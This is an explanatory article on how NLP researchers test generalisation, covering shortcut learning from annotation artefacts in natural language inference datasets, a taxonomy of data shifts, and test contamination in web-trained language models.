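# Systematic generalisation and spurious correlations in natural language processing

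## Why a high test score does not show what a model has learned

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that builds programs to handle human language, for instance to translate it or to answer questions about it. Nearly all such programs are now models that learn from examples, and their makers want them to generalise, which means to succeed on inputs that were not among those examples. Systematic generalisation is a more demanding form, in which a model can apply a rule to all the cases the rule covers, including new combinations of familiar words. A model can also do well by using a spurious correlation, which is a link it should not rely on between some feature of the data and the right answer. Researchers disagree about what exactly makes a link spurious.

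Training uses examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer that people have given for that input. A feature is any property of the input that might bear on the answer, such as the presence of a word or the length of a sentence. The training procedure changes the model's weights, a large set of numbers, in small steps so that the model's answers match the labels more often. The finished weights act as a decision rule, a way of getting from inputs to labels. People don't write this rule themselves, and they can't simply read it off the weights.

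Developers therefore judge the rule by its results. They hold back some of the examples as a test set and report accuracy, the share of test examples the model labels correctly. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers typically made the test set by dividing the available data at random. Scores under this procedure have risen fast. On GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, they rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later.

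### Natural language inference

Much of the debate about what high test scores mean has concerned one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. If the premise is true, "entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" means that it must be false, and "neutral" means that it could be either.

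Two datasets became standard. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 online workers saw captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, of which 10,000 form the test set. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used almost the same method to build the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises, the sentences shown to workers, came from ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone calls and government documents.

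| Dataset | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment |
| SNLI | A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. | A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. | neutral |
| SNLI | A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | contradiction |
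| MNLI | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | entailment |
| MNLI | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | neutral |
| MNLI | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | contradiction |

The labels are majority votes, and the votes are often split, so even a perfect reader of English would probably score below 100%. Of the five people who judged the woman with the umbrella, three chose "neutral", one "entailment" and one "contradiction". Across both datasets, an individual worker's label matched the majority label about 89% of the time. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI answers from a large model that had been marked wrong and found some ambiguity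 in every one.

Models can be applied to this task through fine-tuning or prompting. Both follow pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, which changes the weights again. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual number of labelled examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands. The paper explored prompting with GPT-3, a large language model (LLM) of 175 billion weights. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text with an answer.

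Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, tested a fine-tuned model and a prompted one on the same pairs. RoBERTa-large (355 million weights) scored 93.1% on SNLI and 90.6% on MNLI after fine-tuning on each. GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, was given only an instruction to reply with one of the three labels, and scored 87.9% and 82.6%. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, found a similar gap for small open models. The best of the five they prompted scored 80.9% on MNLI, compared with published figures of 91% to 92% for strong fine-tuned models.

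None of these prompted models is close to today's strongest, so the gap does not show what LLMs can do. A prompted model's score also depends on the prompt. Phi-4-mini, one of the five models, gave every MNLI example the same label when the prompt contained one solved example, but scored within a fraction of a point of the best score when the prompt contained fifteen.

### Two rules with the same score

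A model could score 93% without comparing the two sentences to work out whether they can both be true. A dataset of six pairs is enough to show this. For simplicity, the dataset combines "entailment" and "neutral" into one label, "no contradiction".

| Pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man is playing a guitar. | The man is making music. | no contradiction |
| 2 | A man is playing a guitar. | Nobody is playing an instrument. | contradiction |
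| 3 | Two children are building a sandcastle. | The children are brother and sister. | no contradiction |
| 4 | Two children are building a sandcastle. | The children are not building anything. | contradiction |
| 5 | A woman is riding a horse. | A person is on an animal. | no contradiction |
| 6 | A woman is riding a horse. | There is no horse. | contradiction |

In this table, every hypothesis labelled "contradiction" contains a negation word, and no other hypothesis does. This exaggerates a pattern found in real data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses often created contradictions by adding a negation, probably because this was quick. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025)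 counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training data, all labelled "contradiction".

One rule for the six pairs is to compare the sentences and answer "contradiction" if they cannot both be true of the same scene. Another is to ignore the premise and answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", "no" or "nobody". Both rules get all six pairs right.

Holding some pairs back does not help. There are fifteen ways of choosing two of the six as a test set, and both rules score 100% on every one of them. Pairs of another sort do help:

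| Pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A dog is asleep on a sofa. | The dog is running in a park. | contradiction |
| 8 | A dog is asleep on a sofa. | The dog is not running. | no contradiction |

The negation rule gets both of these wrong. We can use pairs 1 to 4 as the training set and pairs 5 and 6 as the test set. For comparison, we add a third rule, a lookup that returns the stored label for any training pair and "no contradiction" for everything else.

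| Rule | Training pairs 1–4 | Test pairs 5–6 | New pairs 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the stored answer | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Look for a negation | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compare the two sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Shortcuts and the intended solution

Pairs 5 and 6 make up an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, whose data are randomly selected from the same source and in the same way as the training data. Pairs 7 and 8 make up an o.o.d. (out-of-distribution) test, whose data follow a different distribution from the training data. Here, the new pairs reverse the link between negation and contradiction found in the training data.

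The three rows of the last table match a classification that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues drew up for machine learning in general in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They start with all possible decision rules and narrow them to those that fit the training set, then to those that also succeed on an i.i.d. test. Rules that fit the training set but fail the test, like the lookup, have overfitted. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues found a milder case of overfitting in a classifier built on single words and word pairs, which got 99.7% of the sentence pairs right in SNLI's training set and 78.2% in its test set.

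Geirhos and colleagues divide the rules that pass the i.i.d. test into shortcuts and the intended solution, which is the rule people have in mind when they set the task. A shortcut works on the training data and on i.i.d. tests but fails on o.o.d. tests where the intended solution still works. They concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and for most interesting tasks nobody can write it out in full, which is largely why models are trained on examples. The negation rule is a shortcut, and the intended solution is to compare the sentences.

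Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the training data, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the one that mattered.

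### Why more of the same data does not help

The trouble is not that i.i.d. test sets are too small. Take any two rules, f and g. An input can make a difference between their scores only if they give different answers to it. If P is the distribution of the test data, then

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f and g give different answers).

When the two rules never disagree on data from that source, the right-hand side is zero, and their scores are equal however large the test set is. When they disagree on 1% of the data, their scores can differ by at most one percentage point. Ambiguous labels and ordinary mistakes can easily hide a gap that small.

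Cues in real datasets are weaker than in the six pairs, so the i.i.d. score is more informative there. "Nobody is" appears in only about 0.3% of SNLI's training pairs. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67% of SNLI correctly. A model that scores 93% presumably uses more than the cues in the hypotheses, but the score does not show whether it compares the two sentences, relies on cues that involve both, or mixes real comparison with guesses from single words.

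An o.o.d. test can show more about what a model has learned, provided that it changes the features that shortcuts rely on. MNLI includes an o.o.d. test that changes the genre, since five of its ten genres appear only in the development and test data. However, workers wrote all the hypotheses under much the same instructions, so their habits carried over to the new genres, as did any shortcut that relied on those habits. The classifier that had no access to the premise kept most of its accuracy, with 53.9% on the familiar genres and 52.3% on the unfamiliar ones. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI got 72.3% and 72.1%, but these similar scores do not show that it avoided such shortcuts.

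Different out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) tests can give very different pictures of one model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo2, an open LLM, on 128 SNLI examples, using a version of the task where guessing gives 50%. The largest version of the model, with 32 billion weights, scored 98.0% on SNLI and 84.1% on MNLI. It scored only 66.7% on HANS, a set written so that shared words mislead, and 60.7% on SciTail, which draws on science exams. The researchers also tracked the scores through training and removed the part that SNLI accuracy could predict. They found no stable pattern in what remained. Two o.o.d. scores might rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another.

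A low o.o.d. score may not come from a shortcut. SciTail requires some knowledge of science, so a model may do badly on it because it lacks that knowledge. Aluguvelly added slang such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the end of SNLI hypotheses, which leaves the right label unchanged, and the accuracy of a small fine-tuned model, ELECTRA-small, fell from 89.1% to 80.2%. Aluguvelly suggests that the model probably treated the slang as relevant to the label because those words were missing from the NLI training data. Pairs 7 and 8 are more informative than these tests because the negation rule gives a specific wrong answer for each pair.

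For prompted LLMs, it is hard to tell whether test data are i.i.d. or o.o.d. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to find for a model pretrained on so much text. It instead uses a model trained from scratch on simple generated stories, for which a misspelled word is fairly certain to be new. Developers often keep the training data of large models private, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot check whether a test pair is new. Madaan and colleagues could check because they had trained two models themselves. They looked for eight-token overlaps between the test examples and the training text (a token is a word or part of one), and found that these had virtually no effect on the SNLI and MNLI scores. Prompting removes the danger that a model will learn the quirks of a single dataset through long training on it, though Brown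 and colleagues make an exception for correlations that run through the pretraining text as a whole.

Even if a model labels all eight pairs correctly, it may not have learned how negation works. The rule "look for a negation, but reverse the answer if the premise mentions a dog" also labels all eight correctly. Yet anyone who understands "The dog is not running" will understand "The cat is not running", and this rule gets the sleeping cat wrong. No test contains every sentence on which such a rule would fail. Researchers therefore have to decide which successes beyond the training data should count as systematic, and then how to distinguish them from a good fit to the available data.

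## The kinds of generalisation and of data shift that researchers distinguish

Researchers use the term "generalisation test" for very different experiments. Some train a translation system on edited text and test it on social media posts. Others teach a network a made-up command language and test it on commands that combine the familiar words in new ways. A model's failure in one of these experiments is weak evidence of how it would do in the other. *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2022) therefore proposes a taxonomy of such experiments and uses it to classify several hundred of them.

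The taxonomy assigns every experiment one value on each of five axes. Three of the axes describe the data shift, a difference between two data distributions in the experiment, such as those of the training and test data.

| Axis | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | why the researchers run the test | practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness |
| Generalisation type | what the model should be able to carry over to new data | compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness |
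| Shift type | how the distributions differ | covariate, label, full, multiple, assumed |
| Shift source | how the researchers obtained data that differ | naturally occurring, partitioned natural, generated shift, fully generated |
| Shift locus | which stages of training and testing the difference lies between | train–test, fine-tuning train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test, multiple |

### Why researchers run the test

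Researchers with a practical motivation want to know where a model will work, or how to make it work better. Those with a cognitive motivation compare the model with people, or use it to form hypotheses about how people generalise. Those with an intrinsic motivation want to know whether a model has learned the task as its makers intended. Fairness motivates tests on dialects and minority groups, and also some work on efficiency, because a model that learns from little data can serve languages for which little data exists.

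The significance of a failure to generalise depends on the motivation for testing the model. If a model labels sentence pairs by looking for a negation, a company that will only give it pairs like those in SNLI may not mind, but a researcher with an intrinsic motivation would conclude that the model never learned inference. In intrinsic studies, as Hupkes and colleagues describe them, researchers treat a failure to generalise as proof that the model did not learn the intended task. That conclusion is sometimes hasty, since a model can also fail because it lacks a piece of knowledge, as may happen with the science questions in SciTail.

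Researchers can run the same experiment for different reasons. A test with new combinations of words might be meant to show whether a network generalises as people do, or simply which training method scores best. In such cases, Hupkes and colleagues relied on the reasons given in the paper.

### Six types of generalisation

Hupkes and colleagues, following Jürgen Schmidhuber (1990), call generalisation compositional when a model gets the right output for a new input by putting together, in a systematic way, parts it has already learned. In language, the inputs are forms, such as phrases and sentences, and the outputs are their meanings. For instance, "The cat is not running" recombines parts of "The dog is not running" and "The cat is asleep".

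Tests of structural generalisation check whether a model can process or produce grammatical language, regardless of whether it gets the meaning right. In some tests of syntax, researchers remove every example of a construction from the training data and see whether the model learns to handle it anyway. Other tests concern the forms of words, and often follow the "wug" test, in which a child sees a picture of an invented creature called a wug and has to supply the word for two of them, "wugs".

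Structural tests suit language models, which only predict words. Compositional tests need a meaning to check, but a language model's inputs and outputs are both plain text. In 2022 Hupkes and colleagues considered it an open question whether and how one could test such a model for compositionality. In work on compositional tests, "structural" often refers more narrowly to a familiar phrase structure in a new position, and the model has to produce the meaning in those tests.

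The next three types have more to do with the range of a model's uses. Generalisation across tasks has changed form as methods changed. Researchers once trained a model on several tasks together to see whether one helped another, which was the original purpose of the GLUE collection. Later they fine-tuned a pretrained model on each task separately, and then began to prompt pretrained models without further training. After fine-tuning, they usually measured accuracy on a random split, so a study could test generalisation across tasks without testing generalisation within any single task.

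Researchers often study generalisation across languages by fine-tuning a multilingual model on labelled English data and testing it in other languages. One such model, Multilingual BERT, did well even in languages with other scripts, but had systematic trouble with pairs such as English and Japanese, whose word order differs. Researchers also study generalisation across domains, though "domain" has no exact definition. The term covers differences in topic and style, such as those between the genres of MNLI, and Hupkes and colleagues relate it to differences in time period, as when a model trained on older news is applied to this year's.

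The last type, robustness generalisation, is the one that concerns shortcuts. Hupkes and colleagues' definition sets two conditions. What the model learns has to "abstract away from spurious correlations" in its training data, and it has to be "aligned with the underlying generalising solution that humans associate with the task". They describe three situations in which researchers test for robustness:

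- The training data contain annotation artefacts, patterns that come from the way people wrote or labelled the examples, like the negations in SNLI's contradictions.
- A whole field has used one fixed division into training and test data for years. Models have scored much worse on fresh random divisions of the same data than on the standard one.
- Some group of people appears too rarely in the data, or in the wrong company. Classifiers for toxic comments have given "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" often occurs in toxic comments.

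In a compositional test that uses a made-up language, the grammar determines the right answer for every new combination, but to apply the definition of robustness, researchers must already know which solution people associate with the task and which correlations they regard as spurious. This is easy for the negation rule but harder for toxicity, since people disagree about which comments are toxic, and a word that one reader considers irrelevant may be good evidence to another. The shifts in robustness tests are also usually unintended, so researchers may not know about a quirk in the training data until a model has relied on it.

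### Covariate, label and full shift

Let x be an input and y its label. A dataset comes from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of drawing that input with that label. The definition of conditional probability lets us write it as a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The first factor is how often each input occurs. The second is how probable each label is given the input, and in this sense it describes the task. Two datasets can match or differ on each factor, which gives four cases.

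| | Same labels for a given input | Different labels for a given input |
|---|---|---|
| **Same distribution of inputs** | no shift (i.i.d. test) | label shift |
| **Different distribution of inputs** | covariate shift | full shift |

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The six training pairs in the earlier example included none of the same kind as "A dog is asleep on a sofa" followed by "The dog is not running", but the correct label for this pair would have been the same if it had been in the training set. Challenge sets, whose examples are built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, normally involve covariate shift.

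In label shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Suppose that 80% of the training reviews with this phrase are about software, but only 10% of the test reviews with it are. If the model receives only the phrase, the probability that the right label is "negative" falls from 0.8 to 0.1. A model that learned the training data perfectly would then mislabel most of the test reviews with this phrase.

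The correct label for an input can also change over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Researchers rarely use label shift as a test, because it is unclear what a model that generalises well should answer when the same input has one label in training and another in the test.

They usually remove the problem instead, either by training the model further on the new labels or by adding information to the input. If each review starts with "software" or "mascara", the input "mascara: it doesn't run" has the same label in both datasets. Only the proportions of software and mascara reviews differ, so the label shift has become a covariate shift. Naming the task in the prompt also adds the missing information. The same sentence might be "negative" in a test of sentiment and "harmless" in a test of toxicity, and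 the prompt specifies which task the label is for.

A full shift changes both factors. A language model's input is the text so far, and its label is the next word. If we train it on English and test it on German, different texts occur, and the same text can also continue differently. After "die", an English text might continue with "of" and a German one with "Frau". A full shift need not produce such conflicts, because two languages in different scripts may have almost no inputs in common.

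Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure these probabilities for natural text in practice. The boundaries between types of shift depend on convention. Software reviews and mascara reviews differ in much more than one phrase, so strictly, moving from one to the other would be a full shift. However, the survey counts a change of domain as a covariate shift if the task stays the same, unless the paper being classified specifies otherwise.

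#### Two meanings of "label shift"

In much of machine learning, "label shift" instead means a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each label, while p(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. Writers who use the term this way usually call a change in p(y | x) "concept shift", a name that Hupkes and colleagues also mention.

The two meanings pick out different situations. Suppose that half the reviews in the training data are negative, and that the word "broken" appears in 20% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones. Among training reviews with "broken", the share of negative ones is

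(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 91%.

Now suppose that only a tenth of the test reviews are negative, and that nothing else has changed. The share becomes

(0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 53%.

This is a standard example of label shift, as the term is used in machine learning more widely. For a classifier whose only input is whether a review contains "broken", it would be a full shift in Hupkes and colleagues' scheme, because the share of reviews containing the word has also fallen, from 11% to 3.8%.

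#### Why a shortcut can fail under covariate shift

A change in p(x) alone may not seem enough to break a rule that worked in training. It can break a shortcut because a shortcut uses only part of the input. Let z be a feature of the input, for example whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Then

p(y | z) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | x),

where the sum runs over all inputs with that value of z. The last factor stays fixed under covariate shift, but p(x | z) can change, since the test may contain other sentences with negations. The link between the feature and the label can therefore change even though every single input keeps its label. This is what happened to the negation cue in the two pairs about the dog on the sofa.

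*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a taxonomy from the OoDBench+ framework that separates diversity shift from correlation shift. In diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region the training data did not cover. In correlation shift, the test data alter or reverse spurious correlations from the training data. Slang at the end of an SNLI hypothesis is closer to diversity shift, while a reversed negation cue is correlation shift. Both count as covariate shift for Hupkes and colleagues, although only correlation shift targets a particular shortcut.

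### Where the shift comes from

The fourth axis records how much control the researchers had over the difference. Hupkes and colleagues start from a base distribution p(x, y, τ) that covers all the data in an experiment. The symbol τ (tau) stands for the property that the test is about. A partition rule f looks at τ and returns "true" or "false" for each example, and each stage of the experiment has its own rule. The training distribution, for instance, is

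p_train(x, y) = p(x, y | f_train(τ) = true).

In a test of whether a translation model can handle long sentences, τ could be the number of words. The training rule might return "true" for sentences of up to 20 words, and the test rule for longer ones. The property can also be something not visible in the text, such as the date of writing, or a fact about the model, such as how early in training it learned an example.

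With naturally occurring shifts, researchers take two existing collections, such as newspaper text and telephone calls, and control neither the data nor how it is split. With partitioned natural data, they take one existing collection and choose the rule for splitting it, for example by sentence length. A generated shift combines a natural collection with a specially constructed one, which usually serves as the test set. With fully generated data, researchers write the grammar or templates that produce the examples, so they control everything.

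Results are easier to interpret when researchers have more control over the data. If a grammar generated all of it, they can know exactly which combinations the model was trained on. But success on a small invented language may not carry over to English. Hupkes and colleagues knew of very few studies that directly compared results from different sources, so it is uncertain how well scores on generated data predict scores on natural text.

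### Where in the training the shift lies

A modern model may go through pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, and the data can differ between any two of these stages. Let θ₀ be the model's initial weights, θ₁ its weights after pretraining and θ₂ its weights after fine-tuning. With slightly simplified notation, the three stages are

- pretraining: p(θ₁ | pretraining data, θ₀)
- fine-tuning: p(θ₂ | fine-tuning data, θ₁)
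- testing: p(test labels | test inputs, θ₂).

Both training stages also depend on settings such as the size of each weight update. The stages are written as probabilities because training is partly random, so the same data can lead to different weights.

The locus of the shift determines which of these stages an experiment can evaluate. In the train–test locus, a model is trained in one stage and then tested on shifted data. The fine-tuning train–test locus is similar, except that the model has already been pretrained. For example, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2 on SNLI and tested it on other NLI datasets. In the pretrain–train locus, the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data but the final test is i.i.d., so researchers can see whether the pretrained weights are a good starting point for learning something new. In the pretrain–test locus, researchers usually test the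 pretrained model directly, as in prompting. The fifth value, multiple loci, is for studies that examine shifts both before and after fine-tuning.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is whether researchers are studying one particular set of weights, perhaps because thousands of people use it, or the training procedure that produced it. A claim about a procedure requires several training runs, since a single run may do well by chance.

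### Three experiments on the five axes

Applying the axes to three experiments makes them easier to judge. In the first, SCAN, a network trained from scratch on made-up commands has to carry out new ones. In the second, a model fine-tuned on MNLI is tested on the challenge set HANS. In the third, an LLM whose training data is undisclosed, such as GPT-4o-mini, is given the public MNLI test pairs in a prompt.

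| Axis | SCAN | MNLI model on HANS | LLM prompted with MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | cognitive | intrinsic | practical |
| Generalisation type | compositional | robustness | across tasks |
| Shift type | covariate | covariate | assumed |
| Shift source | fully generated | generated shift | naturally occurring |
| Shift locus | train–test | fine-tuning train–test | pretrain–test |

Some of these values are debatable. Hupkes and colleagues give SCAN as an example of fully generated data, and HANS as an example of both covariate shift and a generated shift. The motivations depend on who runs the experiment. A study that used HANS to compare several ways of pretraining would have multiple loci, and therefore multiple shifts. The values for the prompted LLM are the least certain, because its training data may have included the MNLI pairs, and "assumed" means that nobody has checked.

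Hupkes and colleagues propose that authors publish such information themselves on an evaluation card, a small grid that lists the values of all five axes. Authors mark each experiment with its own symbol, so readers can quickly see which kinds of test a model has and has not undergone. The website of GenBench, the project behind the taxonomy, has a tool that generates the cards. A card can also hold more detail than the survey. For example, it can show a covariate shift in fine-tuning together with a label shift between pretraining and fine-tuning, which the survey records only as "multiple".

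### What the survey found

For the survey, Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP papers, for titles and abstracts that contained a form of "generalise" or "generalisation". They removed papers that did not test generalisation under a shift. One author assigned the values for each paper, a second checked them, and a third settled disputes. The preprint covers 449 papers and 619 experiments, and the journal version covers over 700 experiments.

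In the preprint, the practical motivation is by far the most common, and only 3% of the experiments are motivated by fairness. Generalisation across domains is the most frequent type, at more than 30%, while the structural and cross-lingual types are the rarest. The vast majority of experiments concern covariate shift. Almost half use naturally occurring shifts, and 11% use fully generated data. Most involve a shift between training and test data, with or without earlier pretraining, and relatively few cover several stages at once.

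The keyword search probably distorted some of these shares. Papers on several languages often use "transfer" instead of "generalisation", and Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the search also missed papers on fairness. They left out studies that combine text with images or sound, and studies of a model's internal representations. The shares describe the field up to 2022, before most of today's LLMs existed.

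Researchers mostly test compositional generalisation on fully generated data, which they hardly ever use to test robustness. Differences between the results of compositional and robustness studies could therefore come from the data as easily as from the type of generalisation. Over 20% of the studies with a practical motivation use artificially divided or fully generated data, although they are meant to show how a model will do in real use. Researchers most often give practical reasons even for studying compositional generalisation, but Hupkes and colleagues knew of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

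Another mismatch is that most cognitive studies train a network from scratch on data the researchers chose, whereas adults in psychology experiments are more like pretrained models. They have a lifetime of experience with language that the experimenter can't inspect.

### Assumed shift

A study gets the value "assumed shift" when researchers present it as a test of generalisation but neither check how the test data relate to the training data nor rely on earlier work that did. The assumption is sometimes reasonable, because general knowledge of language makes it plausible that the test sentences are unusual. In some cases the researchers had no access to the training data, and in others they had access but published no extensive analysis.

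The share of assumed shifts grew over the five years before the survey. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the use of ever larger, often private training collections. The survey supports this, since assumed shifts occur mostly in the pretrain–test locus, where researchers prompt a model without fine-tuning it and can compare the test set only with the pretraining data. Researchers who fine-tune a model can at least compare the test set with their own fine-tuning data.

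OLMo2's training data are public, but Boglioni and colleagues found that searching such a large collection directly for test sets was harder than they had expected. They tried two indirect methods for detecting test sets in the training data of OLMo2 and of OPT, another open model, but the results were mostly inconclusive. Their seven o.o.d. test sets are therefore known to be new only relative to the fine-tuning data.

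Hupkes and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from research on people, where experimenters have long worked without knowing what a participant has read. One such method is to use invented words. An adult has almost certainly never formed the plural of a word that the experimenter has just made up. This is less certain for an LLM if the invented word comes from a published test, since copies of the test may be on the web.

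### What counts as out of distribution for a web-trained model

In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers have not agreed on what should replace the old comparison of training and test sets. One difficulty is that outsiders often cannot inspect the training data, and this may soon matter more. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) cites a projection that developers will use up the available public text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier. After that, anyone who takes a test set from existing public text should expect models to have trained on it.

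*Contextures* (2025) goes further, arguing that for large pretrained models it is enough to study subpopulation shift, a covariate shift in which every possible test input was also possible under the pretraining distribution and only the proportions change. One of its reasons is that a test sample is very unlikely to be missing from such a large pretraining set. This is more plausible for kinds of text than for single sentences. The web has plenty of reviews, contracts and children's stories, but a sentence of thirty words may well be new, and compositional tests depend on new sentences. Even for kinds of text, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* warns that an LLM's performance can drop abruptly after a severe shift, for example to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

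Even if a test sentence does not appear word for word in the training data, the same content may appear there in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on such rewordings of test items. The gains extended to other questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, which they call "shallow generalization". The other questions were held out, so the models had generalised by the usual definition, but a simple division into seen and unseen strings does not show how much they had learned beyond that one benchmark.

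One response is to go back to small models and data that the researchers control completely. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) does this with strings of letters. The model learns to transform a string in two steps, for example from APPL to NCCY and then to CCYN. If APPL is the only training string, the definitions are exact:

- APPL itself is in distribution.
- PALP is compositional, because it has the same letters in a different order.
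- APPY is out of distribution, because it contains a new letter.

*At the Edge of Understanding* takes a similar approach to its generated stories. It puts a single typing error into each of a chosen share of the words, which controls the strength of the shift as well as its kind. Both papers can define their shifts clearly because their models were trained on so little. No one could sort a web-trained LLM's inputs by whether each letter or word is new to it.

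*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) replaces the division into in-distribution and out-of-distribution data with variants of the training examples at three distances. It criticises studies that compare training methods by their average scores on the two classes, since these do not show how far learning reaches from a given training example. The nearest variant tests transfer to another language, the middle one tells the problem as a different story, and the farthest is a different problem of the same category. Researchers can then see at which distance each training method stops working. Because the distances are relative to the examples used in the experiment, the test is useful even if the model's earlier training data is not fully known.

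### What the taxonomy does not settle

Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy also lacks a measure of distance. A change of a few words and a change of century can both count as covariate shift. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) shows why distance matters. The researchers took pairs of systems in which one was significantly better on a base dataset, and checked whether that system was still better under various shifts. The ranking tended to hold after a simple change of vocabulary, but was much less likely to hold after a very strong change of domain.

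Even two tests with the same values on all five axes can give very different results. PAWS consists of sentence pairs with much the same words in a different order, and Hupkes and colleagues list it with HANS as a challenge set with covariate shift. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT on SNLI and tested it on both. It scored 58.8% on HANS but only 49.7% on PAWS, no better than guessing. The largest OLMo2 scored 69.6% on PAWS, but on SciTail OPT scored 76.8%, 16 points higher than OLMo2. Which of the two models appears to generalise better therefore depends on whether a researcher uses PAWS or SciTail.

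*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) bases its classification on the learner instead of the experiment. It distinguishes three senses of "generalisation", which can mean the process that forms a rule or concept, the product of that process, or the application of the product to new data. In the example of the six sentence pairs, training is the process, "look for a negation" could be the product, and using that rule on a new pair is the application. NLP tests directly measure only the application, so they can miss a difference in the product.

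Ilievski and colleagues also divide the process of generalisation into three kinds. Abstraction forms a general schema from examples, extension applies the schema to further situations, and analogy adapts it to a new context. Existing mathematical theories of generalisation mostly concern abstraction with i.i.d. data, and there are no guarantees for o.o.d. data in the general case. The three kinds do not match the six types of Hupkes and colleagues one to one. Transfer from one task to another resembles analogy, but a compositional test might involve both abstracting a grammatical rule and extending it to new words.

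Unlike the taxonomy, the second scheme has terms for the direction of an error. A model undergeneralises if a change in the input that should not matter strongly affects it, as when the small NLI model lost accuracy after Aluguvelly added slang. A model overgeneralises if it makes confident mistakes because it ignores a difference that does matter. The negation rule is an example, since it gives every hypothesis with "not" the same label. Both errors lower the score on an o.o.d. test, but they need different remedies.

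Even so, someone has to decide beforehand what the model should do. Ilievski and colleagues note that people set this expectation, and that recall is the right strategy for some questions, such as what the capital of France is. Hupkes and colleagues do not offer standard data or procedures for testing, and none of their axes includes a threshold for success. Suppose a model gets 80% of the new combinations in a compositional test right. A researcher with a practical motivation can compare this figure with what an application requires. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has learned the rule needs to explain what the 20% of failures imply, which depends on what it means to have a systematic ability.

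## What systematicity means, and whether a neural network has shown it

The usual account of systematicity comes from a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind works as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They defended the older "classical" theory, in which thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as in a conventional computer program. Today's language models are much larger networks of the general kind that connectionists described.

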